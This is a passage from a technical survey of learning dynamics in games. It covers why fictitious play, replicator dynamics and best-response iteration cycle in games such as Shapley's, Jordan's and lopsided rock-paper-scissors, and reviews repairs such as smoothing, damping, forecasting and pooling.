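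*Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gave the first counterexample, a game in which each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 gets 1 if both players pick the same number. Player 2 gets 1 if its number is one below player 1's, where 3 counts as one below 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, each player picks each number with probability 1/3 and gets 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players begin with 1. Player 2 does better by switching to 3, and player 1 follows. Player 2 then switches to 2, player 1 follows again, and after two more switches both are back at 1. Fictitious play visits these six outcomes in this order. Because the players respond to all past play, they must stay at each outcome long enough to outweigh earlier play. In the long run, each stay lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the ratio θ solves θ³ − θ² = 1), so a full cycle takes nearly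 ten times as many rounds as the previous one.

The latest lap always makes up most of the average, so each action's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. At every switch, the player about to move has a regret of 0.06 and the other player has a regret of 0.22. In every round one player or the other earns 1, and their average payoffs stay between 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

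Shapley's argument applies to a class of games whose payoffs have the same order. It holds under any tie-breaking rule and also when the players move alternately. The starting point matters more than either. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started fictitious play from random mixtures in a representative game of this class, and it reached the equilibrium about one third of the time.

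Small changes to the payoffs can produce other behaviour. *Dynamics in Games* (2012) describes a family of games that includes Shapley's game at β = 0. In this family, player 2 also loses β on a match, and player 1 earns β in the three outcomes that pay nothing in Shapley's game. At β ≈ 0.618, multiplying player 2's payoffs by β makes the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and fictitious play converges. Below that value, fictitious play approaches a periodic orbit. Between 0.618 and about 0.9 it is chaotic, and above 0.9 there is a periodic orbit in the opposite direction. Fictitious play can also fail to converge in coordination games, as Foster and Young showed by example in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*.

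With three players, the updates can cycle for ever even if each player has only two actions. In a game that Jordan published in 1993, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each side with equal probability.

In continuous time, suppose that the total length of play grows by a factor λ from one switch by any player to the next, and that each player's average is measured on a scale from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). A player whose average is −a when it switches to heads takes one interval between switches to bring the average up to 0, so λ = 1 + a. It then plays heads for two more intervals, which raises the average to a = 1 − 1/λ². Therefore λ = 2 − 1/λ², and the solution above 1 is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Each player's share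 of heads swings between 19% and 81%. Almost every starting point leads to this cycle.

Payoff-gradient dynamics do not reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game either. When one player's strategy is slightly off equilibrium, the player whose payoff depends on it moves off equilibrium too, and these errors grow as they pass around the three players.

### Rock-paper-scissors in which losing costs more

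Neither Shapley's game nor Jordan's is symmetric, and in both the players keep separate mixtures. But the same failure occurs with one shared mixture in rock-paper-scissors, if a win pays 1, a loss costs 2 and a draw pays 0. The deviation payoffs are

u(rock) = σ(scissors) − 2σ(paper), u(paper) = σ(rock) − 2σ(scissors), u(scissors) = σ(paper) − 2σ(rock)

The only symmetric equilibrium is the uniform mixture, where each action has an expected payoff of −1/3. If each of P players earns the average result of its matches against all the others, the deviation payoffs are the same for every P, so the number of players makes no difference.

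The table shows fictitious play from a start on rock, with ties going to the action listed first.

| Action played | Steps in a row | Total steps | Mixture at the end (rock, paper, scissors) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Paper | 4 | 5 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.56 |
| Scissors | 10 | 15 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Rock | 22 | 37 | 0.62, 0.11, 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Paper | 46 | 83 | 0.28, 0.60, 0.12 | 0.32 |
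| Scissors | 94 | 177 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 190 | 367 | 0.58, 0.14, 0.28 | 0.30 |

Each phase lasts twice as long as the one before, plus two steps. In a million steps the run changes action only 18 times. The mixtures at the ends of successive rock phases approach (4, 1, 2)/7, and those at the ends of paper and scissors phases approach the same numbers in rotated order. These three points are the corners of the Shapley triangle, which surrounds the equilibrium. Along its sides the regret stays between 0.286 and 0.321, about a tenth of the range of payoffs.

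As in symmetric zero-sum games, every action earns zero against itself, so in continuous time the highest average payoff shrinks towards zero. But each action wins 1 against one action and loses 2 to another, so the three deviation payoffs always add up to −1. At the equilibrium all three are −1/3, so the highest is not zero. The mixtures whose highest payoff is zero form the triangle.

If a win gives 1 and a loss gives −1, the payoffs of the three strategies add up to zero. The highest can be zero only if all three are, so the average approaches the equilibrium. If a win gives 2 and a loss gives −1, the highest payoff is always at least 1/3, and the switches speed up until the mixture reaches the equilibrium.

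In rock-paper-scissors games with unequal payoffs, fictitious play cycles if the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three wins, and converges if it is smaller. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) compares two such games that look much alike. In the first, the wins are 2, 3 and 3 and every loss is 1, so fictitious play converges to the equilibrium. In the second, every win is 1 and the losses are 2, 3 and 3, so fictitious play approaches a Shapley triangle.

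The order in which actions take over does not depend on these sizes. *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) derives this order from the general principle that an action can replace the current best response only if it does at least as well against that response as the response does against itself. Only paper can follow rock, because scissors loses to rock.

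### Replicator dynamics spirals outwards

In the unfavourable game, replicator dynamics moves away from the equilibrium too. In continuous time, the logarithm of the product σ(rock) · σ(paper) · σ(scissors) changes at the rate Σ (u(a) − ū), summed over the three actions, which works out as

−(3/2) · Σ over a of (σ(a) − 1/3)²

The rate is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the product falls towards zero and the mixture approaches the edge of the simplex. In the zero-sum version the rate is zero and the mixture circles. In the favourable version the rate is positive and the mixture spirals inwards.

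Near the edge, the population spends long periods almost entirely on one action. While nearly everyone plays rock, paper's probability grows at rate 1 and scissors' probability shrinks at rate 2. After a stay of length T, scissors' probability has been multiplied by e^(−2T). It recovers at rate 1 during the paper phase, so that phase must last 2T. Each stay is therefore twice as long as the one before, as in fictitious play.

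On a computer, the run soon stops cycling because rounding sets one of the probabilities to zero. If the probability of scissors rounds to zero during a rock phase, paper takes over and nothing can displace it, so the run stays on paper with a regret of 1.

Projected gradient ascent also fails, whatever the step size. A step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η + 7η², which exceeds 1 for every positive η. In El Farol, by contrast, the method fails by overshooting, and a short enough step works. In continuous time the distance grows about 3.35-fold with each turn around the equilibrium, until the mixture reaches the edge of the simplex. The mixture then circles at a steady pace, because the projection keeps no record of how long an action has been unused.

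The average over the steady cycle is uniform here, and it matches the equilibrium because the payoffs treat the three actions alike. This need not happen in other games. In the losing game of Benaïm and colleagues, best-response iteration also visits the three actions equally often, but the equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41), and the uniform average has a regret of 0.22.

### Why the averages of replicator dynamics follow best responses

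In the same game, the length of each phase doubles under both fictitious play and replicator dynamics. In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) found that best-response dynamics and the time averages of replicator dynamics behave alike in the long run. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) later gave a general theorem in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*.

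Their proof takes three steps. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio σ(a)/σ(b) changes at the rate u(a) − u(b), so at time t it equals its starting value plus the difference in total payoffs. In a two-player game, the total payoff of an action is t times its payoff against X, the average of all mixtures so far. The current mixture is then

σ(a) proportional to σ₀(a) · exp(t · u(a against X))

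where σ₀ is the starting mixture. This is a softened best response to the average, and it hardens as time passes. If play starts from the uniform mixture, an action that trails the best one by 0.1 against X has a probability of at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005, at time 100. Finally, by the definition of an average,

dX/dt = (σ − X) / t

which is the equation of continuous fictitious play, with a nearly exact best response in place of an exact one.

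From any start that uses every action, the long-run behaviour of X must therefore be one that the best-response dynamics can produce. If X converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, X approaches the set of equilibria even though the mixture itself may keep circling. In the unfavourable game, X must approach either the equilibrium or the Shapley triangle. The theorem does not determine which, but Hofbauer and colleagues cite a more direct argument by Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer that most runs approach the triangle.

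The theorem extends to more than two players if payoffs are linear in the mixture, as when each player plays a two-player game against each of the others. It does not cover general games with three or more players. In some three-player games, replicator dynamics follows a closed orbit whose average is not an equilibrium.

Neither following payoff differences nor averaging the result eliminates this kind of cycling. The outcome can even be misleading about which actions matter. Hofbauer and colleagues cite a game in which replicator dynamics ends up entirely away from the game's only correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept that includes every Nash equilibrium.

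### Descending the gains in the same game

Gradient descent on gains, which lowers the sum G of positive gains, does solve unfavourable rock-paper-scissors. Let r be the distance of a mixture from the uniform equilibrium. Along any straight line away from the equilibrium, G rises at a rate of at least 1.87 − 2r, and r is never more than 0.82. The rate is therefore always positive, so G has no local minimum other than the equilibrium, and a small enough downhill step always brings the mixture closer to it.

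With a fixed step size of 0.01, the mixture ends up within about 0.022 of the equilibrium, where the regret is below 0.05. Shrinking the step size over time removes the remaining error. The advantage is specific to games like this one, because G has poor local minima in some others.

### Two impossibility theorems

An update rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current mixture and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no deterministic, smooth, continuous-time uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. The result applies to replicator dynamics.

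The theorem does not directly limit an analyst who updates one shared mixture in a symmetric game. All players have the same payoff function, so a rule that uses one player's payoffs already uses everyone's, and a ban on using the other players' payoffs has no effect. Gradient descent on gains is a coupled rule in general games because it needs every player's payoffs, but in a symmetric game it needs only one payoff function.

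In 2023 Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove dropped the restriction on payoff information and considered any continuous rule, in discrete or continuous time, that maps the players' current mixtures to the next ones. They count a rule as convergent only if play cannot keep returning to any point that is not an equilibrium, even with arbitrarily small disturbances along the way. They proved that in some games no such rule converges. In their example the equilibria form a closed loop. A set that attracts play from the whole space of mixtures in this way must have the same overall shape as that space, which has no hole, so the loop cannot be such a set.

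That example is degenerate, meaning that a slight change in payoffs destroys its special structure. A stronger result holds for approximate equilibria if the tolerance is small enough. There is then a set of games with positive measure for which no continuous rule converges to the approximate equilibria, so a randomly drawn game has a positive chance of being one of them. Both results concern players with separate mixtures and a single rule that has no memory or randomness and must converge from every start. Restarting from many mixtures and discarding the failures, as Wiedenbeck and Brinkman do, requires only that some starts converge.

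### How bad the average can be

Even when fictitious play cycles in a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret of each player's average strategy after t steps is at most (t + 1)/(2t). *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (Goldberg, Savani and colleagues, 2011) restates this bound, which is due to Conitzer.

The action chosen at step s was a best response to the opponent's first s − 1 choices, so no other action would have earned more in total over those steps. Over the remaining t − s + 1 steps, it can earn at most 1 less per step than another action. Its average shortfall is therefore at most (t − s + 1)/t, and averaging this over all s from 1 to t gives (t + 1)/(2t). The bound is 0.505 after 100 steps and never drops below one half. This bound does not hold for best-response iteration. If two players earn 1 for choosing different actions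 and 0 for choosing the same one, its regret is 1 at every step.

Goldberg and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be much better than one half when there are many actions. Their example is a symmetric game with 4n actions. Both players start on the same action, so they always share one mixture. The last 2n actions form a ring. Each of these earns about 1 against itself and the n actions before it, slightly more against its immediate predecessor, and 0 against the rest. Fictitious play goes round the ring for ever, in blocks that are each longer than the previous one by a small fixed percentage.

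Nearly all of the average then lies on the most recent n actions. The newest action earns about 1 against them, but two players who both draw from the average earn only about one half, because each is about equally likely to have the newer action. The regret therefore stays close to one half for large n, even though playing every action on the ring with equal probability is an equilibrium.

The guarantee has little practical value, because a regret of half the payoff range would fail any useful filter. It also requires payoffs to be linear in the opponent's mixture, and the payoffs in the El Farol game are not.

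### How common cycles are in random games

Researchers have measured how often cycling occurs in games with random payoffs, mostly under best-response dynamics in which players hold single actions and take turns. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, drew every player's payoffs independently and let the players move in a fixed order. They call a game convergent if the players eventually stop switching. The share of convergent games goes to zero as either the number of players or the number of actions grows. With three players and two actions each, the share is about 70%.

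These games are not symmetric, but a similar calculation works for best-response iteration in a symmetric game. After one step, all players choose the same action, and each later step replaces it with the best reply to everybody playing it. If all payoffs are independent random draws, this reply is equally likely to be any action. The process is then a random map from the set of actions to itself, whatever the number of players. The table compares it with Wiese and Heinrich's setting for two players. The first figure in each cell is the share of games that settle from every start, and the second is the chance of settling from one random start.

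| Actions | Two players, independent payoffs, taking turns | Symmetric game, one shared mixture, any number of players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% / 87.5% | 75% / 75% |
| 10 | 39% / 48% | 24% / 37% |
| 100 | 5% / 17% | 3% / 12% |

In random games of this kind, best-response iteration on a shared mixture is less likely to settle when there are more actions, but adding players makes no difference.

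When players move separately, the order of moves can determine whether they reach a pure equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* compares a fixed cyclic order with one in which a randomly chosen player moves each time. In large games with three or more players, the fixed order almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, while the random order almost always does if one exists. About 63% of large random games have at least one. In a three-player example, the fixed order repeats the same four outcomes for ever, but a random order eventually lets the right player move and break the loop. With two players the order makes no difference. A symmetric game with one shared mixture has no order of moves to randomise.

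Randomness in the choice of action also helps players avoid cycles. In two-player games with many actions, players who move to any better reply usually reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, while players who always move to the best reply tend to enter cycles.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, count the cycles in random two-player games, including symmetric ones, and treat pure equilibria as the shortest cycles. With n actions, the expected number of cycles grows as (1/2) log n for independent payoffs and as (3/4) log n for symmetric games. In both cases the longest cycle has a length of order √n. Symmetric games have 2 − 1/n pure equilibria on average, compared with 1 for independent payoffs. If the players always receive the same payoff, the only cycles are pure equilibria.

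Their symmetric case is relevant to a shared mixture because both players have the same table of best replies. Each cycle of three or more actions in that table corresponds to a loop that best-response iteration can follow for ever. A cycle of two actions corresponds to a pair of equilibria in which the players choose different actions. Players who take turns settle at one of these equilibria, but players who share a mixture alternate between the two actions.

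These results all concern single actions and are of little help in predicting how rules that use mixtures will perform. Rock always loses to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, so the table of best replies is the same in all three versions of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play nevertheless converges to the equilibrium in two of them, but not in the one where a loss lowers the payoff by more than a win raises it. When best replies cycle, the average may or may not settle, depending on the sizes of the payoffs.

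In 2019, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer ran several learning rules, including fictitious play, replicator dynamics and reinforcement learning, on random two-player games that ranged from zero-sum to common-interest. According to Karelas and colleagues, the cycles of best replies in a game predicted whether these rules converged. This suggests that the structure of a game can keep both best-response and payoff-gradient rules from converging, though it does not rank the rules.

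When players' interests are closely aligned, best responses can even have the advantage. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) let all players switch to their best replies at once. They prove that with two players and many actions, play almost always ends up alternating between two outcomes, each next to a different equilibrium. The chance of reaching this cycle within 11 steps is at least 95%.

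In simulations with three or more players, the probability that best-response play reached a pure equilibrium approached 1 as the number of actions grew. Best-response play was also much faster than softmax policy gradient, a payoff-gradient method common in reinforcement learning. The gradient method found equilibria with moderately higher payoffs, but players earned more along the way under best responses. The results also held for games whose payoffs were only strongly correlated. In all these games the players could end up on different actions, which a shared mixture does not allow.

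## Changes that repair fictitious play and best-response updates

Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, in potential games and, according to *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026), in symmetric games with an evolutionarily stable mixture that uses every action. It can cycle in other games, and it can be very slow even where it converges. Researchers have tried changing how players respond, how far the mixture moves, which mixture players respond to and who moves when.

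### Smoothing the response

Smooth fictitious play replaces the single best action with a mixture that favours better actions. Suppose a player values the expected payoff plus λ times the entropy of its own mixture ρ, a measure of how evenly the mixture is spread. It then maximises

Σ ρ(a) · u(a) − λ · Σ ρ(a) · log ρ(a)

Setting the derivatives equal across actions makes u(a) − λ · log ρ(a) the same for every action, so

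ρ(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ over b of exp(u(b)/λ)

This is the softmax, or logit, response with temperature λ. It approaches the best response as λ falls to zero and the uniform mixture as λ grows. In the original version, each player draws an action from ρ and adds that action to its running average. An analyst can skip the draw and move the mixture directly towards ρ.

Smoothing also moves the rule's fixed point. At a fixed point, the mixture equals the softmax response to itself, so actions with higher payoffs have higher probabilities. But at an exact equilibrium all the actions in use have the same payoff, so the softmax would give them equal probabilities. The fixed point is therefore an exact equilibrium only if that equilibrium is uniform. For example, suppose that in a two-player game action 1 has payoff 0.9 − s and action 2 has payoff s − 0.9, where s is the probability of action 1.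 The equilibrium is s = 0.9, and smoothing pulls s towards one half.

| Temperature λ | Response to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) in the 3-player example | Fixed point of the two-action game | Regret there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.89 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 1 | (0.59, 0.19, 0.22) | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 10 | (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The regret from this bias is at most λ log A. At a fixed point σ, switching to the best action cannot raise the sum of payoff and entropy term, so the regret is at most λ times the entropy of σ, and that entropy is at most log A. So and Ma use a bound of this kind, in which the error is proportional to the temperature.

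A high enough temperature can stop a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors with a loss of 2 and a win of 1, payoff differences push the mixture away from equilibrium. Under the continuous version of smooth fictitious play, a small deviation from equilibrium grows at the rate 1/(6λ) − 1, so the mixture returns to equilibrium if the temperature λ is above 1/6 and moves away if it is below. Smoothing adds no bias here because the equilibrium is uniform. In a less symmetrical game, the analyst has to balance the bias against the risk of cycling.

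When players keep separate mixtures, smoothing does not lead them to mixed equilibria of potential games. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, prove that in almost all potential games with two actions per player, play converges with probability 1 to a neighbourhood of a pure equilibrium, and the neighbourhood shrinks as λ does. Near a mixed equilibrium, differences between the players' mixtures grow. This helps engineers who want each device to settle on one action, but an analyst looking for a shared mixture has to constrain the players to use the same one.

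### Changing the step

Damped fictitious play, which Perolat and colleagues tested in mean-field games, keeps the step constant:

σ ← σ + γ · (e(b) − σ)

Discounting multiplies the weight on past play by 1 − γ at each step, so a long history no longer keeps the average from changing quickly. In the symmetric common-interest game with ten actions, ordinary fictitious play took about 18 million steps to make action 10 the best response. Discounting with γ = 0.01 reduces this to about 1,600.

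The drawback is a permanent error at mixed equilibria. In El Farol with γ = 0.01, the probability of going eventually alternates between 0.4975 and 0.5025. The regret is about 0.01 with 100 opponents but about 0.1 with 10,000, because payoffs are steeper in the larger game. An analyst would have to reduce γ as the number of players grows to keep the regret from growing too.

A step that shrinks more slowly than 1/t lets play adapt faster but leaves a larger error. In *On Robustness Properties in Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015) prove convergence in common-interest games for any steps that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. Their theorem covers players who all respond to one pooled mixture, as in a symmetric game. With steps of t^(−0.7), an action that takes over after 10,000 steps needs about 440 more to reach half of the average, compared with another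 10,000 under 1/t steps. But steps at that point are about sixteen times as large as 1/t steps, as is the error they leave at a mixed equilibrium.

In Markakis and Santorinaios's almost greedy fictitious play, each step instead moves both players' mixtures towards their best responses by the fraction η, between δ and 1, that minimises the duality gap. The small minimum δ breaks ties that stall the unrestricted version. The gap is convex in η, so a binary search finds the best η in about 50 rounds.

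Markakis and Santorinaios state a convergence rate of order 1/(κT) after T steps, down to a gap of order √(δ/κ). The constant κ is based on the ratio of the best response's lead over the next-best action to the gap. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because their proof needs a lower bound on this ratio, but they define κ as its largest value, and they could not bound κ. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to zero near the mixture (1/3, 2/3, 0), where paper and scissors almost tie but the gap is still about 2/3. A proof would have to show that the run avoids such mixtures.

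The experimental results are stronger. On random zero-sum games, the gap fell roughly as 50/T with 50 actions per player and 500/T with 500. Ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001 in a 50-action game, while the new rule took about 4 seconds. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.0001, the gap stopped falling just below 0.01, so δ has to be tiny.

The search takes little computation only because payoffs in a two-player game are linear in the mixture. With more players, every trial value of η requires recalculating the deviation payoffs, and the regret along the line can have several local minima. Markakis and Santorinaios tested only zero-sum games and suggest potential games as the next step.

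### Responding to a forecast

Two other variants keep the 1/t step but change the mixture to which players respond. In anticipatory fictitious play, by Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, players first work out the ordinary best response b, add it provisionally to the average, and then respond to the result:

σ′ = (tσ + e(b)) / (t + 1), then σ ← (tσ + e(b′)) / (t + 1), where b′ is the best response to σ′

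Each step therefore takes two best-response calculations, while optimistic fictitious play takes one. Like optimistic multiplicative weights, it counts the latest payoffs a second time as a forecast of the next ones, then chooses the action with the highest total.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the highest score rises only when another action overtakes the one being played. Ordinary fictitious play picks the current leader, which another action may overtake during the step. With a forecast, the player instead picks the action predicted to lead after the step, so the highest score rises only when the forecast is wrong.

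In rock-paper-scissors from a shared start on rock, both variants play rock once, paper twice and scissors twice, then repeat rock, paper, scissors indefinitely. The gap is zero at every third step and 2/t at the others, so it stays at or below 0.01 from step 200. Ordinary fictitious play needs about 18,000 steps to do the same.

The 1/t rate has been proved for few games. Cloud and colleagues show that the gap falls as 1/t in cyclic games with three or four actions, and in a class of games where each action narrowly beats the one before, however players break ties. For all zero-sum games, they prove only the very slow rate that Robinson's argument gives for ordinary fictitious play. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that the players' combined cumulative regret stays bounded under the optimistic rule, which also gives a gap of order 1/t, but only when each player has two actions and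 the game has a unique equilibrium that uses both.

Tests suggest that the advantage is wider. Cloud and colleagues compared the rules on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, after equal numbers of best-response calculations. The anticipatory rule was ahead in half of the games after about six calculations and in essentially all by 130. Its reinforcement-learning version lowered estimated exploitability from 10.6 to 7.4 in a small fighting game, but made no difference in a gridworld version of rock-paper-scissors. The table gives cumulative regret after 10,000 steps in tests from *Optimism Without Regularization*, averaged over 100 random starts. Dividing the regret by 10,000 gives the duality gap.

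| Game | Actions per player | Fictitious play | Optimistic fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped rock-paper-scissors | 15 | 235.6 | 2.9 |
| Ring-shaped rock-paper-scissors | 50 | 242.7 | 2.5 |
| Random payoffs | 15 | 116.2 | 4.3 |
| Random payoffs | 50 | 177.0 | 13.0 |

Outside zero-sum games, a one-step forecast helps much less. After t steps it shifts the average by only about 1/t, so in the long run play still follows the best-response dynamics. In the rock-paper-scissors game with large penalties for losing, the anticipatory rule still plays each action for about twice as long as the one before. In the ten-action common-interest game, both variants need about 11 million steps instead of 18 million. Cloud and colleagues describe an older continuous-time rule, Shamma and Arslan's derivative action fictitious play (2005), which extrapolates from the mixture's rate of change.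 It can stabilise some equilibria that ordinary fictitious play moves away from, but the proofs also require a fixed amount of smoothing.

*Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extends forecasting to any finite game. Its rule combines a more elaborate forecast with entropy smoothing and discounting of the past. The rule keeps each player's cumulative regret below a constant of order N³ · log² K for N players with K actions. This guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the N³ factor makes the bound very loose for a hundred players.

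### Inertia and turn-taking

When all players switch at once, they can miss an equilibrium that any one of them would reach by switching alone. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found simultaneous best responses alternating between two outcomes in two-player random potential games. If only one player switches during such a cycle, the pair reaches an equilibrium. Inertia makes this likely. Under inertia, each player switches to its best response with probability α and otherwise repeats its last action. With α = 1/2, the two players break the cycle after two rounds on average.

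With many players, α has to be small. If 101 players all start at home in El Farol and α = 1/2, about 50 go to the bar in the first round, give or take 5. If 55 turn up, about 27 of them leave in the next round. With α = 0.02, about one leaves, and attendance settles near 50. In a symmetric game with one shared mixture, inertia has the same average effect as damped best-response iteration with γ = α, so it has the same step-size problem.

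Random turn-taking avoids simultaneous switches and usually finds a pure equilibrium in large random games that have one, as the comparison of playing orders showed. Taking turns does not speed up averaging in zero-sum games. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that when two players of Matching Pennies take turns in fictitious play, their cumulative regret still grows at least as fast as √T from nearly all the starting mixtures it considers. Taking turns does help gradient steps in zero-sum games.

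### Responding to pooled frequencies

In a game with hundreds of players, ordinary fictitious play requires each player to track every opponent's action frequencies separately. In *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2013) let players track only the average frequency of each action and respond as if every opponent played that average as a mixed strategy. They prove that this average converges to the set of symmetric equilibria in potential games whose potential does not depend on which player takes which action.

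Pooling greatly simplifies the computation. If users of a radio network choose among channels, the number of opponents on a channel has a binomial distribution under the pooled mixture, whereas separate frequencies require a sum over many combinations of users. But pooling does not improve convergence in a symmetric game, because all players make the same calculation. Apart from ties, the method is then fictitious play on one shared mixture, the rule that Wiedenbeck and Brinkman found ineffective. Pooling also rules out equilibria in which players act differently, even if everyone would earn more in them.

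Swenson and colleagues ran it with 10 channels and 50, 200 or 500 users who exchanged estimates only with their neighbours. The distance to equilibrium fell at about the same speed in each case. They measured distance between mixtures, which the 1/t step reduces at a similar pace whatever the payoffs. Regret could behave differently, because in El Farol the same distance leaves more regret as players are added. Another run with 400 users reached the same equilibrium with local exchange of estimates as with full information.

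*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (Kara and Başar, 2025) has each player record how often each division of opponents among the actions has occurred, counting only how many opponents chose each action. With three actions and five players, this reduces a payoff table from 243 entries to 45. In polymatrix games, where payoffs are sums over pairs of players, these records give the same expected payoffs as separate frequencies for each opponent, so players make the same choices as in ordinary fictitious play. The smaller table helps when players must learn their payoffs by trial. In a noisy four-player rock-paper-scissors game, the aggregate version learned the payoffs and approached the equilibrium faster than the ordinary version.

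In other games the aggregate version can settle far from equilibrium. One example is El Farol with 100 opponents and a bar that becomes unpleasant when more than nine tenths of them attend. Players who start alike always move together, so they only ever record a full bar or an empty one. Going seems worthwhile whenever the bar has been full in less than half of the rounds, so each player ends up going half the time. In the symmetric equilibrium each player goes with probability close to 0.9, and the regret at one half is about 0.25. Joint strategy fictitious play, which Swenson and colleagues summarise, averages the payoffs that each action would have earned in past rounds, so it has the same problem. Marden, Arslan and Shamma, who designed it, added inertia, which breaks up these joint moves.

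### Which repairs are gradient methods in all but name

Smoothing the best response with a softmax changes the type of rule. At a high temperature λ, the softmax response is approximately 1/A + (u(a) − m)/(Aλ), where m is the unweighted mean of the payoffs. A damped step of length γ towards this response is a step of projected gradient ascent with η = γ/(Aλ), plus a pull of strength γ towards the uniform mixture. In El Farol, the damped step multiplies a small error by 1 − γ − ηL/2, compared with 1 − ηL/2 for projected gradient ascent, so the two rules have nearly the same limit on step size as players are added. If the temperature instead falls as 1/(ηt), the smooth response to average play in a two-player game is exactly multiplicative weights, so it has the same slow worst cases in common-interest games.

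With the other repairs, fictitious play is still a best-response method. Almost greedy fictitious play sets the step length from the size of payoffs, but each step still moves towards a single pure action. Anticipatory and optimistic fictitious play also add one pure action per step, so near a mixed equilibrium their error cannot fall faster than 1/t. Damping and inertia change only how much of the mixture moves.

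Of the changes covered here, only the pooled version has a published test on a finite symmetric game with dozens of players or more, and that test did not compare it with a gradient method. Almost greedy, anticipatory and optimistic fictitious play have been tested on two-player games, mostly zero-sum ones. For smoothing, the closest evidence comes from Guo and Laurière's mean-field games, where softened fictitious play was sometimes better than the ordinary version and sometimes worse.
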